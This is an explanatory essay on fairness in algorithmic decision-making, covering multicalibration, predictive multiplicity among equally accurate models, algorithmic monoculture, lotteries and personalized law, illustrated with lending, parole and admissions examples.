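Calibration guarantees that the lender's scores match actual default rates across many borrowers. It doesn't require the lender to use much information about each one. If 30% of borrowers with two missed payments default, a score of 30% for all of them is calibrated. But if 100 of 1,000 such borrowers had been in hospital and only 10 of those 100 defaulted, the score is 20 percentage points too high for the hospital group.

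Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a stronger condition, called multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. It requires scores to be approximately calibrated within every group in a specified collection, and the groups may overlap. The algorithm finds a group whose scores don't match its outcomes, shifts those scores, and repeats. Lowering the hospital group's scores from 30% to 10%, for example, cuts the sum of its squared errors from 13 to 9. Because each correction reduces the error, the process must end, and the extra protection need not make the predictions less accurate.

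With twenty yes-or-no features, the collection can include 77,520 groups that each fix the values of four features, such as renters under 30 with a recent hospital stay and two missed payments. Among a million applicants, these groups average 62,500 people each, which is plenty for measuring a default rate. The lender can therefore check Ruth's score against thousands of overlapping groups even if nobody else has her full record.

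Checking calibration within many groups takes more data than checking ordinary calibration. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), halving the permitted error takes roughly eight times as many cases if the number of groups may grow as the error shrinks, compared with four times for ordinary calibration.

Multicalibration cannot cover every possible group. For example, a 30% predicted chance of default was too high for all the borrowers who received that score and then repaid, but no one could have picked them out beforehand. Only perfect predictions would be right for groups like this. Multicalibration protects groups that are large enough to measure and that someone could recognize from the data in advance.

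### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

Many writers on fairness say that if scores are calibrated within each racial group, a given score "means the same thing" whatever the person's race. Hu (2024) disputes this in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* with the example of Emily, a 20-year-old white woman who scores 8 on a model calibrated by race and by age but not by sex.

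| Group that Emily belongs to | Share with the predicted outcome, among those scoring 8 |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

Interpreting Emily's score of 8 requires knowing which group to use for her, and calibration doesn't determine that. Hu adds that someone who knew the right group for each person could look up its rate and wouldn't need the assurance that calibration is supposed to give. Multicalibration covers more groups, but an imperfect model always leaves some with misleading scores.

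Hu's argument refutes a lender's claim that Ruth's score must be right for her because its scores are calibrated for women. It is a weaker objection to using calibration as a test. An auditor who finds the 67.5% has found a real fault and can correct it without knowing Emily's own probability, if she has one.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that Emily has a true probability in the sense the reference class problem requires, and concludes that the problem is "not actually a problem". On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which selects some facts about a situation and turns them into a number. Emily's 67.5%, 70% and 80% are not estimates of a true figure, so no row is the correct one. Höltgen's view is that people should choose a method that is likely to be calibrated on the sets of cases they care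 about, meaning that the predictions for a set add up to the number of events in it.

If a lender accepts 8,000 applicants with an average predicted default risk of 12%, and the predictions are calibrated on that set, 960 will default. The lender can plan for that number without knowing which applicants will default. Höltgen also shows why a method's good record is evidence that it will keep performing well. If a method were off by 20 points on average over a large population, fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 cases would show an error below 5 points.

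This is a good answer for a lender that makes thousands of similar loans and cares about the total, but Ruth is applying for only one. Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for over a few grave decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment, and suggests judging the policy and its reasons instead of the single act.

The reply also leaves open whose sets matter. The lender wants correct totals for the loans it makes, while Ruth wants the lender to be right about people who fell ill. So the reference class problem becomes a question of which groups the lender owes accuracy. That question can't be answered statistically, but a regulator can decide it, and applicants can dispute the decision.

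### Why coarse rules have a cost

If no class is a person's true class, a lender might prefer a few broad classes that everyone can understand. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that this has a drawback. In their model, an applicant's merit depends on features, not group membership, but members of a disadvantaged group are less likely to have the features that go with high merit. A simple rule puts applicants with the same values for some features into one class, ignores their other features, and gives them all the class's average score.

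They measure efficiency by the average merit of the people admitted, and equity by the disadvantaged group's share of the places. They prove that for every simple rule that lumps together people of different merit, there is a more complex rule that is never worse on either measure and is better on both for some number of places.

One of their examples is a college that stops reading application essays. Suppose 200 applicants have the same grades, and 100 are advantaged and 100 disadvantaged. Sixty of the advantaged applicants and 30 of the disadvantaged applicants wrote strong essays. Students with strong essays later average 80 in their exams, and the others average 60. The college has 90 places.

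| Admission rule | Average exam mark | Places for the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and hold a lottery | 69 | 45 |
| Admit disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, then hold a lottery for the rest | 71 | 55 |
| Admit everyone with a strong essay | 80 | 30 |

The second rule beats the first on both measures, as the theorem implies. The third uses the essays most fully and produces the best marks, but the disadvantaged group loses a third of its places. A college that only adds features may therefore end up with less equity. To gain on both measures, this college has to treat two applicants with equally strong essays differently because of their group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that the better rule may use group membership, and note that admissions offices often consider disadvantage in an applicant's schooling or neighborhood. The law may forbid them from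 using race or sex in the same way.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's other main result is harder to avoid. Without the essays, advantaged applicants average 72 and disadvantaged ones 66, so a college that wants high marks has a reason to prefer the advantaged group. Once it reads the essays, group membership adds no information. Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this with a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in employers' callbacks widened after local laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records. Similarly, a lender that knows about Ruth's hospital stay has less reason to guess her health from her age.

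Both results assume that the decider knows the true merit of every fully described type of applicant, but it doesn't when there are a million types with one person in each.

### How predictable are people's lives?

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 scientific contest in which researchers submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds. The models used rich data from a study that had interviewed more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a layoff. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best entries only modestly beat a regression with four variables.

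Later work on the same families suggests that those six outcomes weren't unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 from more than 15,000 features recorded by age 9, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median score was 0.03. If 20% of people have an outcome, a calibrated model with that score typically gives a person a prediction only about 7 percentage points away from 20%. The median gain over a regression on a single feature was 0.01. Cantrell and colleagues also removed very rare features because these tended to make the predictions worse. A long hospital stay could easily be such a feature.

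The predictions were based on only 2,121 families, covered outcomes six years ahead, and didn't use the newest methods. Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as household income at 0.53. A lender predicts over a shorter period and knows how the applicant has paid before, so it should do better than the median.

Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, used a far larger sample, training models on official records of about 4 million Dutch residents to predict who would have a child within three years. The best model identified 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of those it predicted would have a child had one. Adding records beyond about 100,000 made little difference. A fine-tuned language model did slightly worse than an older tree-based method, as did a version of life2vec, a model first trained on records of six million Danes. *LifeSentence*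 (2026), which trains a language model on written life histories, gives a more hopeful view of prediction and cites life2vec's success in predicting deaths.

Some of the remaining error is due to chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated the chances of conceiving, losing a pregnancy and contraception failing, and found that this randomness makes perfect prediction impossible, though the best models were still well short of the limit it sets. Models trained on a survey of fewer than 1,000 people predicted at least as well as those trained on millions of records. The survey had asked people whether they intended to have children, and predictions became much less accurate when the researchers removed that answer. Asking people can reveal information that years of records leave out, although loan applicants have more reason than survey respondents to give a convenient answer.

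For many outcomes, people whose records differ in a hundred ways are nearly alike as far as anyone can predict. A model will still give them different scores, partly because of which past cases happened to be in its data. If a lender charges Ruth 1% more than her neighbor because of such a difference, the price is individualized but reflects little knowledge about either of them.

### Consistency without matching cases

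Fine scores also take away people's ability to plan around a rule and to compare their treatment with someone else's. Under the coarse rule, Owen knew that two missed payments would get him refused. Nobody can plan around hundreds of variables, as Jorgensen said of criminal justice. Owen could also compare himself with Ruth, but with twenty features on file, the lender can nearly always point to some difference between him and anyone it approved. A promise to treat identical records identically would then hardly ever apply, which makes it nearly as empty as the version of the maxim that, in Westen's argument, applied to nobody. Customers who no longer share a class may also stop sharing costs, as happens when insurance pools break up.

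Even when no two people's records match, a model can be smooth, meaning that small differences between people make only small differences to their treatment, as the distance condition in individual fairness requires. An auditor can test for smoothness by changing one field slightly and running the model again. A single decision tree often fails this test. If it splits at an income of $30,000, someone who earns $29,999 might score 28% and someone who earns $30,001 only 12%. A forest reduces these jumps by averaging trees that split in different places. The lender's 25% threshold then creates a jump again, unless applicants close to it get an intermediate outcome, such as a smaller loan or a second review.

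Reasons can also stay stable from one applicant to the next. If a hospital stay explains Ruth's missed payments, it should explain the next patient's too, even after the lender retrains its model, unless the lender can say what has changed. To check, an auditor could take 1,000 records with missed payments, add a hospital stay to each, and see how the risk scores change. Suppose the predicted risk falls for most people but rises for renters under 30. The pattern may be real, or the model may have learned it from four unrepresentative tenants. The lender should have to find out which, because applicants can't do so without a matching case to compare with their own.

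The lender can follow the same procedure for everyone even if no two applicants share a single feature. It can ask them all the same questions, tell them all that they may send a letter, and use the same test to decide whose file an officer reads. But if the form leaves out illness, the lender will misjudge every patient by following that procedure. Applicants therefore need some say in what the lender checks. It could publish the list of groups for which it tests its scores and let people propose additions. Ruth could then ask it to include borrowers who had been in hospital.

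## What if equally accurate models disagree about the same person?

Suppose a random forest gives Ruth a 20% risk of default, low enough for a loan. The lender then trains the forest again on the same past borrowers. The new forest is just as accurate overall, but it gives Ruth a 30% risk, so the lender refuses her even though nothing about her has changed. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person.

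### Where the disagreement comes from

Training usually involves chance. A random forest builds each tree from a random selection of past borrowers and features, and a neural network starts from random weights. The past borrowers are also a sample, and a different sample would have produced a different model. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) note in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that some people's predictions change radically when a single other person joins or leaves the training data. The lender also has to choose a method, a list of features and which years of data to use.

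This disagreement matters mainly because the lender can't tell which model is best. An accuracy of 80%, measured on 2,000 borrowers, has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the lender can't confidently rank a model that scores 80% below one that scores 80.5%. Statisticians call the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one the "Rashomon set", after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

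Suppose three such models judge five applicants, and everyone except Owen would repay.

| Applicant | True outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pairs of models that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Repays | Refuse | Lend | Lend | 1 of 3 |
| Nadia | Repays | Lend | Refuse | Lend | 1 of 3 |
| Ivan | Repays | Lend | Lend | Refuse | 1 of 3 |
| Mei | Repays | Lend | Lend | Lend | 3 of 3 |
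| Owen | Defaults | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 3 of 3 |

Each model is right about four people out of five, but each wrongly refuses someone different. One way to measure multiplicity is to count the people who get conflicting answers, here three out of five. Another is to calculate, for each person x,

agreement(x) = pairs of models that agree about x / all pairs of models

and then average over everyone. That gives 60%, the chance that two models drawn at random agree about a randomly chosen applicant.

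The table shows a worst case, because no two models make the same mistake. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) proves a lower limit on average agreement, which is exactly 60% for three models with 80% accuracy. If all three models had wrongly refused Ruth and nobody else, their accuracy would have been the same, but they would have agreed about everyone. The amount of multiplicity therefore can't be determined from accuracy alone, because it depends on whether the models make mistakes about the same people.

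### How often do models disagree in practice?

Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. They built 78 scoring models from the records of 17,542 releases. Each model adds up points for facts such as education and age at first offense. The models had nearly equal error rates in training. For 1,881 people released in 2019, two models chosen at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The models mostly disagreed about people close to the cutoff, even though they weighted the facts quite differently.

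This is much better than the worst case. If 78 models each misjudged about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the single models Singh and Castillo started from, they could agree as little as 54% of the time. It is also less alarming than earlier research, which often found substantial disagreement, including on COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped. They required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a prisoner's score and that error rates be similar across groups, so fewer models qualified.

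The 91% agreement is less reassuring for a prisoner, though, because about three people in ten would have received a different answer from at least one of the models. A wider search might have found acceptable models that disagreed about even more people. The models are also wrong about a third of people, and since they agree 91% of the time, they must often be wrong about the same people.

Disagreement between models affects a person only if it changes a decision. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does at a selective American university, with 19,545 applications. They trained one model on the previous year's applicants and another on the previous two years'. The models were similarly accurate, but they put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the score range. Admissions officers saw the score from one of the two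 models, chosen at random.

Among applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The experiment rules out an average effect much larger than one percentage point, but with an admission rate of only 4%, one more point would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. The result is good evidence that the officers didn't simply follow the score, and weaker evidence that the choice of model affected nobody.

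The 73.2% figure also looks worse than the Catalan one partly because it measures disagreement across ten categories rather than two. A small change in a score is more likely to put someone in a different category when there are more categories.

Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences. The university used the scores only to direct officers' attention and never set a cutoff, so the finding doesn't apply to a lender that refuses everyone above 25%. It may not apply to all human reviewers either. Lee and colleagues cite a study of Virginia courts in which higher risk scores led judges to impose longer sentences.

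Even a single model can give different answers on different computers, because chips differ in how they round numbers and in what order they add them. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, the records and the threshold fixed and changed only how the computer ran the model. They used a small language model to make 204,204 yes-or-no decisions about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. They read its scores directly, so the usual randomness in how language models choose words did not affect the decisions.

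Standard 32-bit arithmetic gave the same decisions as a more precise reference. A faster setting, which rounds some numbers to about three significant digits, changed 41 decisions on one graphics chip and 39 on another. Only about 22 decisions changed on both chips. All the changed decisions were close to the threshold.

Heavier rounding had a larger effect. An 8-bit format that companies use to run models cheaply changed 4.1% of the decisions about hospital readmission, a task on which the model was barely better than guessing. The 8-bit version of a larger model selected 54% of people in an employment task, compared with 45% for the more precise version. It also passed a test for equal selection of men and women that the more precise version had failed. Zhang and Chu don't conclude that the 8-bit version was fairer, because it failed the same test when they made it select as many people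 as the more precise version. The milder rounding changed no result of the fairness tests they had planned in advance.

Forty decisions in 200,000 is very few, but the finding is in one respect more worrying than the effect of retraining. Everyone at the lender knows when it has a new model, whereas moving the old model to a cheaper server may change who gets a loan without anyone thinking that the rule has changed.

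### Does an arbitrary refusal wrong anyone?

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) argues that a single arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong the person it goes against. Suppose an employer interviews only people with purple shoelaces. An applicant who objects that this is a silly way to find good workers is claiming that the employer owes it to her to pursue its own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no such duty. An employer who rejects people for their race does wrong them, but the wrong is in using race and would remain even if the policy were profitable.

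On this view, the fact that an equally good model would have approved Ruth does not by itself give her grounds for complaint, because the lender had to choose some model.

The argument is about fields such as hiring and lending, where private decision-makers set their own aims. It is much less convincing for a prison service, which acts for the public and owes prisoners a justification. If a parole board keeps someone in prison because officials happened to install one of 78 equally good models, the need to pick one is a poor justification.

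Even the lender's answer to Ruth is incomplete. Accuracy is a reason to use one of the good models, but it isn't a reason to refuse her when those models disagree about her. As far as the data show, lending to her would be about as good for business as refusing. The lender could therefore decide on other grounds, such as her need for a new boiler, at little or no expected cost.

Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary rule becomes a moral problem when many deciders use it, or use different rules built on the same data. Each refusal might be permissible alone, but together they can shut someone out of a whole field of work or credit for no good reason. This can happen even if the rules pass every test of fairness between groups, because the excluded people need not belong to any recognized group.

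Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, retell the story of Kyle Behm, whom one company after another rejected. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring test, which seems to have lowered his score because of a mental health condition. Jain and colleagues report that over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, use one vendor's hiring software. Some may adapt it, so a shared vendor doesn't always mean identical decisions. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) attributes the reliance on shared vendors partly to cost, since few organizations can afford to build their own system, and describes the result as a severe bottleneck that people have to pass through to reach many different opportunities.

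### Does a shared model shut more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs. Suppose three people apply to two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share a ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. If they use different rankings, they may hire a different pair, but one person still goes without a job. When every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left without a job either way.

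They also deny that a shared model is always more likely to exclude a whole group, such as an ethnic minority. If every available model ranks some group last, sharing a model guarantees that some group loses out. If no model does this, sharing is safer, because a group can still miss every job under separate models. A shared model also makes discrimination easier to find, since investigators have only one ranking to examine.

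The reply works well for a fixed number of jobs at one time, but the same people could still lose every year if firms keep using the same ranking. The reply is weaker for loans, because a lender with a threshold will lend to anyone who meets it. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that separate models give applicants a better chance under a fixed threshold, but say that this amounts to imagining more jobs. It is easier to imagine more loans, at least while lenders have money available.

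In the table of five applicants, if all three lenders use model A, they all refuse Ruth and Owen. If each lender uses a different model, Ruth has two offers and only Owen has none. The "systemic exclusion rate", Jain and colleagues' term for the share of people whom every decider refuses, then falls from 40% to 20%.

Separate models give bad borrowers more chances to be approved too. Suppose each model wrongly refuses 20% of the people who would repay and wrongly approves 10% of those who would default. If three lenders share a model, 20% of good borrowers find no lender and 10% of bad ones find one. If each lender uses its own model and the models' errors are independent, fewer than 1% of good borrowers find no lender, but 27% of bad ones find one. Real models' errors overlap, as they did in Catalonia, so both changes would be smaller.

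If every bank uses the same model, Ruth gets the same answer everywhere and loses her second chance. Two offices of the same bank owe her consistency because they apply one policy, and so do two judges who apply the law of one state. Competing banks have made no joint promise to her, and she benefits when their decisions differ. A shared model therefore suits a welfare agency with a working appeals system better than a credit market.

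Using different models can also improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for any one firm than the alternatives. A second firm that uses its own method may recognize a good candidate whom the first firm misjudged, while one that uses the first firm's algorithm repeats the mistake.

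Hedden and Raghavan agree that information is lost when firms drop their different methods for one that is no better. They suggest combining all the methods into a single shared model, which could do at least as well as the separate ones. They doubt this is practical, and it would require competing firms to hand over their models.

### Averaging the models

A single lender can more easily combine its own models by training many, averaging their scores for each applicant, and applying its threshold to the average. In the table, a majority vote of the three models judges every applicant correctly because each model misjudges different people. A majority vote would not help anyone whom most of the models misjudged.

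Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, explain why combining models also produces stable predictions. For any two models,

D = 2 × (E₁ + E₂ − 2E)

where D is the average squared gap between their predictions, E₁ and E₂ are their mean squared errors, and E is the error of their average. Suppose one model gives Ruth a 20% risk, the other gives her 40%, and she repays. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, and the average prediction of 30% has an error of 0.09. D is then 2 × (0.20 − 0.18) = 0.04, which is the square of the 20-point gap. The equation means that two models can differ widely only if averaging them would noticeably reduce the error. Once there is little left to gain from averaging, they must nearly agree.

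They apply this to "stacking", a method that fits a weight to each model's predictions and adds up the weighted predictions. If two teams each stack k models, the expected squared gap between their results is at most four times the reduction in squared error that either team could expect from doubling k. Suppose going from 50 models to 100 would reduce the squared error by 0.0005. Two separately built stacks of 50 would then typically differ by at most about 4.5 percentage points. A lender can keep doubling the number of models until the error stops falling.

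Combining 50 models takes more computing time and makes the lender's decisions less clear. An applicant can check a short list of points by hand, but not a weighted sum of 50 models. The lender also still uses a threshold, so an applicant close to it can get different answers from two runs.

### Leaving the borderline cases to a person

The lender could let the models abstain when they disagree. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) describes a test that sends a case to a human expert if the models' average prediction is close to the threshold or if small changes to the input make their predictions vary a lot. In experiments with language models, using several models instead of one substantially reduced the number of wrong predictions that nobody checked, but moderately increased the number of cases sent for review.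 No such test catches cases where the models confidently agree on the wrong answer.

Review gets expensive if many cases are borderline. In Catalonia, reviewing every person on whom any of the 78 models disagreed would have meant reviewing about 560 of 1,881 people. Review may also add little, as it did with most of the bail judges, unless the reviewer has information the models lack.

The decider could also follow the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favor. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any acceptable model produces. On their test data, this method was 71% accurate, compared with 65% for a typical single model of the same kind. It wrongly classed about 200 fewer people as likely to reoffend, but missed about 75 more reoffenders. The tool now in use misses far more than that, though the extra 75 still matter to their victims.

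This policy fits punishment better than lending, where the lender would bear the cost of every doubtful loan. It can also become more lenient as models are added to the pool, because a new model can lower someone's lowest score but never raise it. A large enough pool might clear nearly everyone. Someone has to decide which models are good enough to include, and that decision partly determines how lenient the policy is.

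### Correcting the models where they disagree

Roth and colleagues argue that if two equally accurate models disagree about many people, they can't both be as good as the data allow. Their four-step method uses the disagreement to determine where to look for a mistake.

1. Find the people whose two scores differ by more than a chosen amount, such as 5 percentage points.
2. Divide them into those to whom the first model gives the higher score and those to whom the second does.
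3. In each group, compare both models' average prediction with what actually happened. If the group is large and the averages are far apart, at least one model must be clearly wrong.
4. Shift the wrong model's scores for that group to match the true rate, then start again.

Suppose the first model gives 1,000 past borrowers an average risk of 30%, the second gives them an average of 10%, and 14% of them defaulted. The first model is 16 points too high, so the lender lowers its scores for these borrowers by 16 points. This reduces the model's mean squared error within the group by 0.16², or about 0.026. As with multicalibration, every correction reduces the error, so the process has to end. When it does, the two models give almost everyone almost the same score.

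The final model may be of a different type from the two that went in. Roth and colleagues think earlier researchers kept finding multiplicity because they looked for the best model of one type, such as a decision tree of limited depth. A restricted type can contain several equally good models that a correction from outside that type would improve.

In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) tested a version of the method on four datasets, each with 25 good models. They counted how often two models' predictions for a person differed by more than 5 points. Reconciliation reduced these disagreements by 90.5% to 99.8%. Its accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than that of simply averaging the models. Some of the agreement comes from the design, because their version moves the losing model towards the group's average prediction as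 well as towards the true outcomes.

Reconciliation requires outcome data that a lender may not have, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It therefore can't easily correct a model that is too harsh on them. Reconciliation also leaves errors that both models share. It also doesn't solve the reference class problem, since agreement on a score for Ruth doesn't make that score her true probability.

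A few people will still have two different scores after reconciliation. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, who gains nothing from knowing that the models agree about the other 99%. They answer that because so few people are left, a decider can treat them generously, either by sending them to a panel of experts or by using whichever score is better for them. Reconciliation is a useful first step before human review because it reduces the number of files that reviewers have to read.

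### Drawing lots

Some disputes remain because there are more good candidates than places. Jain and colleagues argue that decision-makers should often use a lottery in such cases. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, in which people have claims to a good because of what they need or deserve. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either outright overrides the other's claim, while a lottery at least gives each a chance. Broome adds that if equal claims deserve equal chances, it would be odd for a slightly weaker claim to deserve none. He therefore favors weighted lotteries.

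In the simplest version, each person's chance is their claim divided by the total:

chance of person i = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

If three people with claims of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 compete for one place, a lottery weighted by their claims gives them chances of 45%, 40% and 15%. An ordinary ranking would always give the place to the first person.

Jain and colleagues think uncertainty strengthens the case for lotteries, because ranking people treats small differences between their scores as known facts. In a widely used census dataset, the recorded features of 95% of people occur among both high and low earners. Lotteries also keep deciders from all rejecting the same people. If five employers each interview the top 10 of the same 100 applicants on a shared ranking, 90 people get no interview. If each employer draws 10 names at random, about 59 get none. More people would get interviews, but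 the number hired would stay the same.

Lotteries reduce accuracy. When Haghighat and colleagues picked one of their 25 models at random for each person, accuracy was between 1% and 4% lower than when they averaged the models. A weighted lottery over all applicants could lower it much more, since it would sometimes choose the person with a claim of 0.3. Limiting the draw to candidates whom the good models can't separate would avoid most of this loss. Many people also dislike having a machine decide about them by lottery, and a refused applicant can't learn from the result what to improve.

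The argument from claims is strongest for scarce goods such as kidneys and school places. It doesn't support drawing lots over who goes to prison, because one person's freedom doesn't require another's imprisonment. Loans fall between these two cases. Before drawing lots between Ruth and Owen, the lender should look for missing facts. A call to the hospital might show that their claims were never equal.

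## Should rules themselves differ from person to person?

A lender applies the same rule to Ruth and Owen, whatever it decides about them. In *Personalized Law* (2021), the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Porat propose letting the rule itself vary from person to person. Lawmakers would set a law's aim, such as safe roads, and an algorithm would determine what each person has to do to serve it.

If rules were personalized, a dangerous driver would get a lower speed limit than a careful one. Shoppers prone to mistakes would have longer to cancel a purchase, and each patient would see the drug warnings that matter most for their health. One man would pay $97 for a parking offense that would cost his poorer friend $39. Finland already bases traffic fines on the offender's daily disposable income, and car insurers price each driver's risk. In UChicago News' *Could personalized laws help create a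 more equal society?*, Porat says lawmakers mostly couldn't go further until recently because they lacked the data.

### One tolerated risk, two speed limits

Suppose lawmakers will tolerate one injury per million miles on a certain road, and that a driver's risk rises with the square of her speed:

risk = k × (v / 50)²

Here v is the driver's speed in mph, and k is the number of injuries she would cause per million miles at 50 mph. The average driver has a k of 1, so a single limit for everyone would be 50 mph. Setting the risk to 1 for each driver instead gives v = 50 / √k, which is 71 mph for a safer driver with a k of 0.5 and 41 mph for a riskier one with a k of 1.5.

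| Policy | Safer driver's limit | Riskier driver's limit | Injuries per million miles (safer, riskier) | Total time if each drives 100 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One limit for both | 50 mph | 50 mph | 0.5, 1.5 | 4 h 0 min |
| Same risk from each | 71 mph | 41 mph | 1.0, 1.0 | 3 h 52 min |
| Shortest total time | 64 mph | 44 mph | 0.8, 1.2 | 3 h 49 min |

If the two drivers cover equal distances, they cause the same number of injuries under all three policies. The personal limits in the second row save eight minutes of driving. Lawmakers could instead lower both limits until the total time was four hours again, which would cut injuries by about 7%. Ben-Shahar asks what privacy is worth if data-driven rules could prevent 30% of American road deaths, or 12,000 a year. His figure is only a supposition. To reach it, drivers would have to differ more than these two do, or everyone would have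 to slow down. The calculation also holds only if cars doing 41 and 71 mph can share a road safely.

The same idea could apply after an accident. Negligence law generally requires people to be as careful as a reasonable person. Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016), in *Personalizing Negligence Law*, propose replacing this with a "reasonable you" standard. In their example, an accident does $100 of harm, and low, medium and high care cost $6, $16 and $26. With medium care, safe people have a 5% chance of causing an accident and risky people have a 15% chance. If there are equal numbers of each and everyone takes medium care, care and accidents together cost an average of $26 per person. If courts require only low care from safe people and high care from risky ones, the average falls to $23.

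Accidents also fall from 10% to 7% on average. But safe people now cause an accident 11% of the time, because the law allows them to take less care, while risky people cause one only 3% of the time. Someone injured by a safe driver also gets no compensation, since the driver met her own standard.

### Is a different rule an unequal one?

In *What Is Personalized Law?*, Ben-Shahar answers the common objection that citizens should be equal before the law by quoting Justice Felix Frankfurter: "there is no greater inequality than the equal treatment of unequals". On this view, a single speed limit is unequal because it lets one driver pose three times the danger of another. Ben-Shahar adds that uniform laws often help the wrong people. For example, everyone has the same consumer protections, but educated and affluent shoppers benefit most.

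This is a good reply to the objection that two different limits are unequal simply because they differ. But it doesn't establish which differences between people should count, and Westen made the same criticism of the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. Riskiness is an easy choice for speed limits, but measuring it fairly is harder. Ben-Shahar accepts that the law must not classify people as more dangerous because of discriminatory policies towards them, but even a driving record can reflect such policies.

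Ben-Shahar also describes each person as "a pool of one", with a rule of their own. That is an exaggeration, because the algorithm has to estimate a driver's k from other people's crashes. A driver with a limit of 41 mph could make the same complaint as the English pupils.

Gillis (2024) warns in *Unstable Personalized Law* that personal rules would be as unstable as the scores they are based on. A driver's speed limit could drop from 71 to 60 mph when the government retrained its model, even though her driving hadn't changed. A lender can send a borderline applicant to a reviewer, but that would take too long for a driver, who needs to know her limit immediately.

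### Commands without reasons

Endicott and Yeung (2021) argue in *The Death of Law?* that commands tailored to each person would replace law instead of improving it. Law governs through general rules, which give officials a reason for acting beyond their own say-so. People can then hold the state responsible for its rules and take responsibility for their own lives. A command generated from patterns in data gives officials no such reason.

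Under personal rules, people can be at least as well informed at the moment they act as they are under general ones. Endicott and Yeung imagine a "legal satnav", a phone app that tells each person what the law requires of them there and then. A driver would find "your speed limit is 44" clearer than "drive reasonably". Planning ahead is harder, because a nurse who wants to know whether she can reach tomorrow's shift by eight needs to know tomorrow's limit, which may depend on the rain and on how she brakes tonight.

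The objection about reasons is stronger. In *Law is Impersonal*, Endicott imagines a tax office that analyzes everyone's spending and bills each person for what they can afford. Such a tax might fit people's means better than an income tax. But a taxpayer couldn't find out why she owed that amount, and no official could justify it to her.

Endicott and Yeung also discuss a proposal by Porat and Lior Strahilevitz for people who die without a will. An algorithm would infer from their data who they wanted to inherit their property. Endicott and Yeung reply that the law of wills exists to let people decide for themselves, which is a different aim from satisfying their preferences. If preferences were all that mattered, an accurate enough algorithm could overrule a signed will. This argument is convincing for signed wills but less so when there is no will, because the usual default of spouse first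 and children next also decides on the dead person's behalf.

The two sides agree on a good deal. Endicott and Yeung would accept computer-assessed driving tests and personal limits on drinking before driving. Ben-Shahar would mostly keep voting and other constitutional rights uniform, because they have public value as well as value to each holder. Endicott and Yeung add that a uniform voting age expresses the community's refusal to rank its members by the maturity of their judgment.

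Günther (2026) raises a broader doubt by asking whether using AI to tell everyone exactly what to do in each situation, and to hinder them from disobeying, would fulfill the ideal of law or reflect a misunderstanding of how fallible people live together under norms. Personal speed limits don't have to go that far, since drivers could still break them.

### Who chooses the aim?

Ben-Shahar and Porat claim that personal rules serve any aim better than uniform ones, an advantage they call the "precision benefit". Eidenmueller (2022), in *Why Personalized Law?*, calls this benefit a distraction from the question of which aim to pursue. He thinks the best justification for personalized law is the utilitarian one, that it would maximize total welfare. In his view, a state that pursued this aim without compromise, using data on everyone, would become a "totalitarian dystopia".

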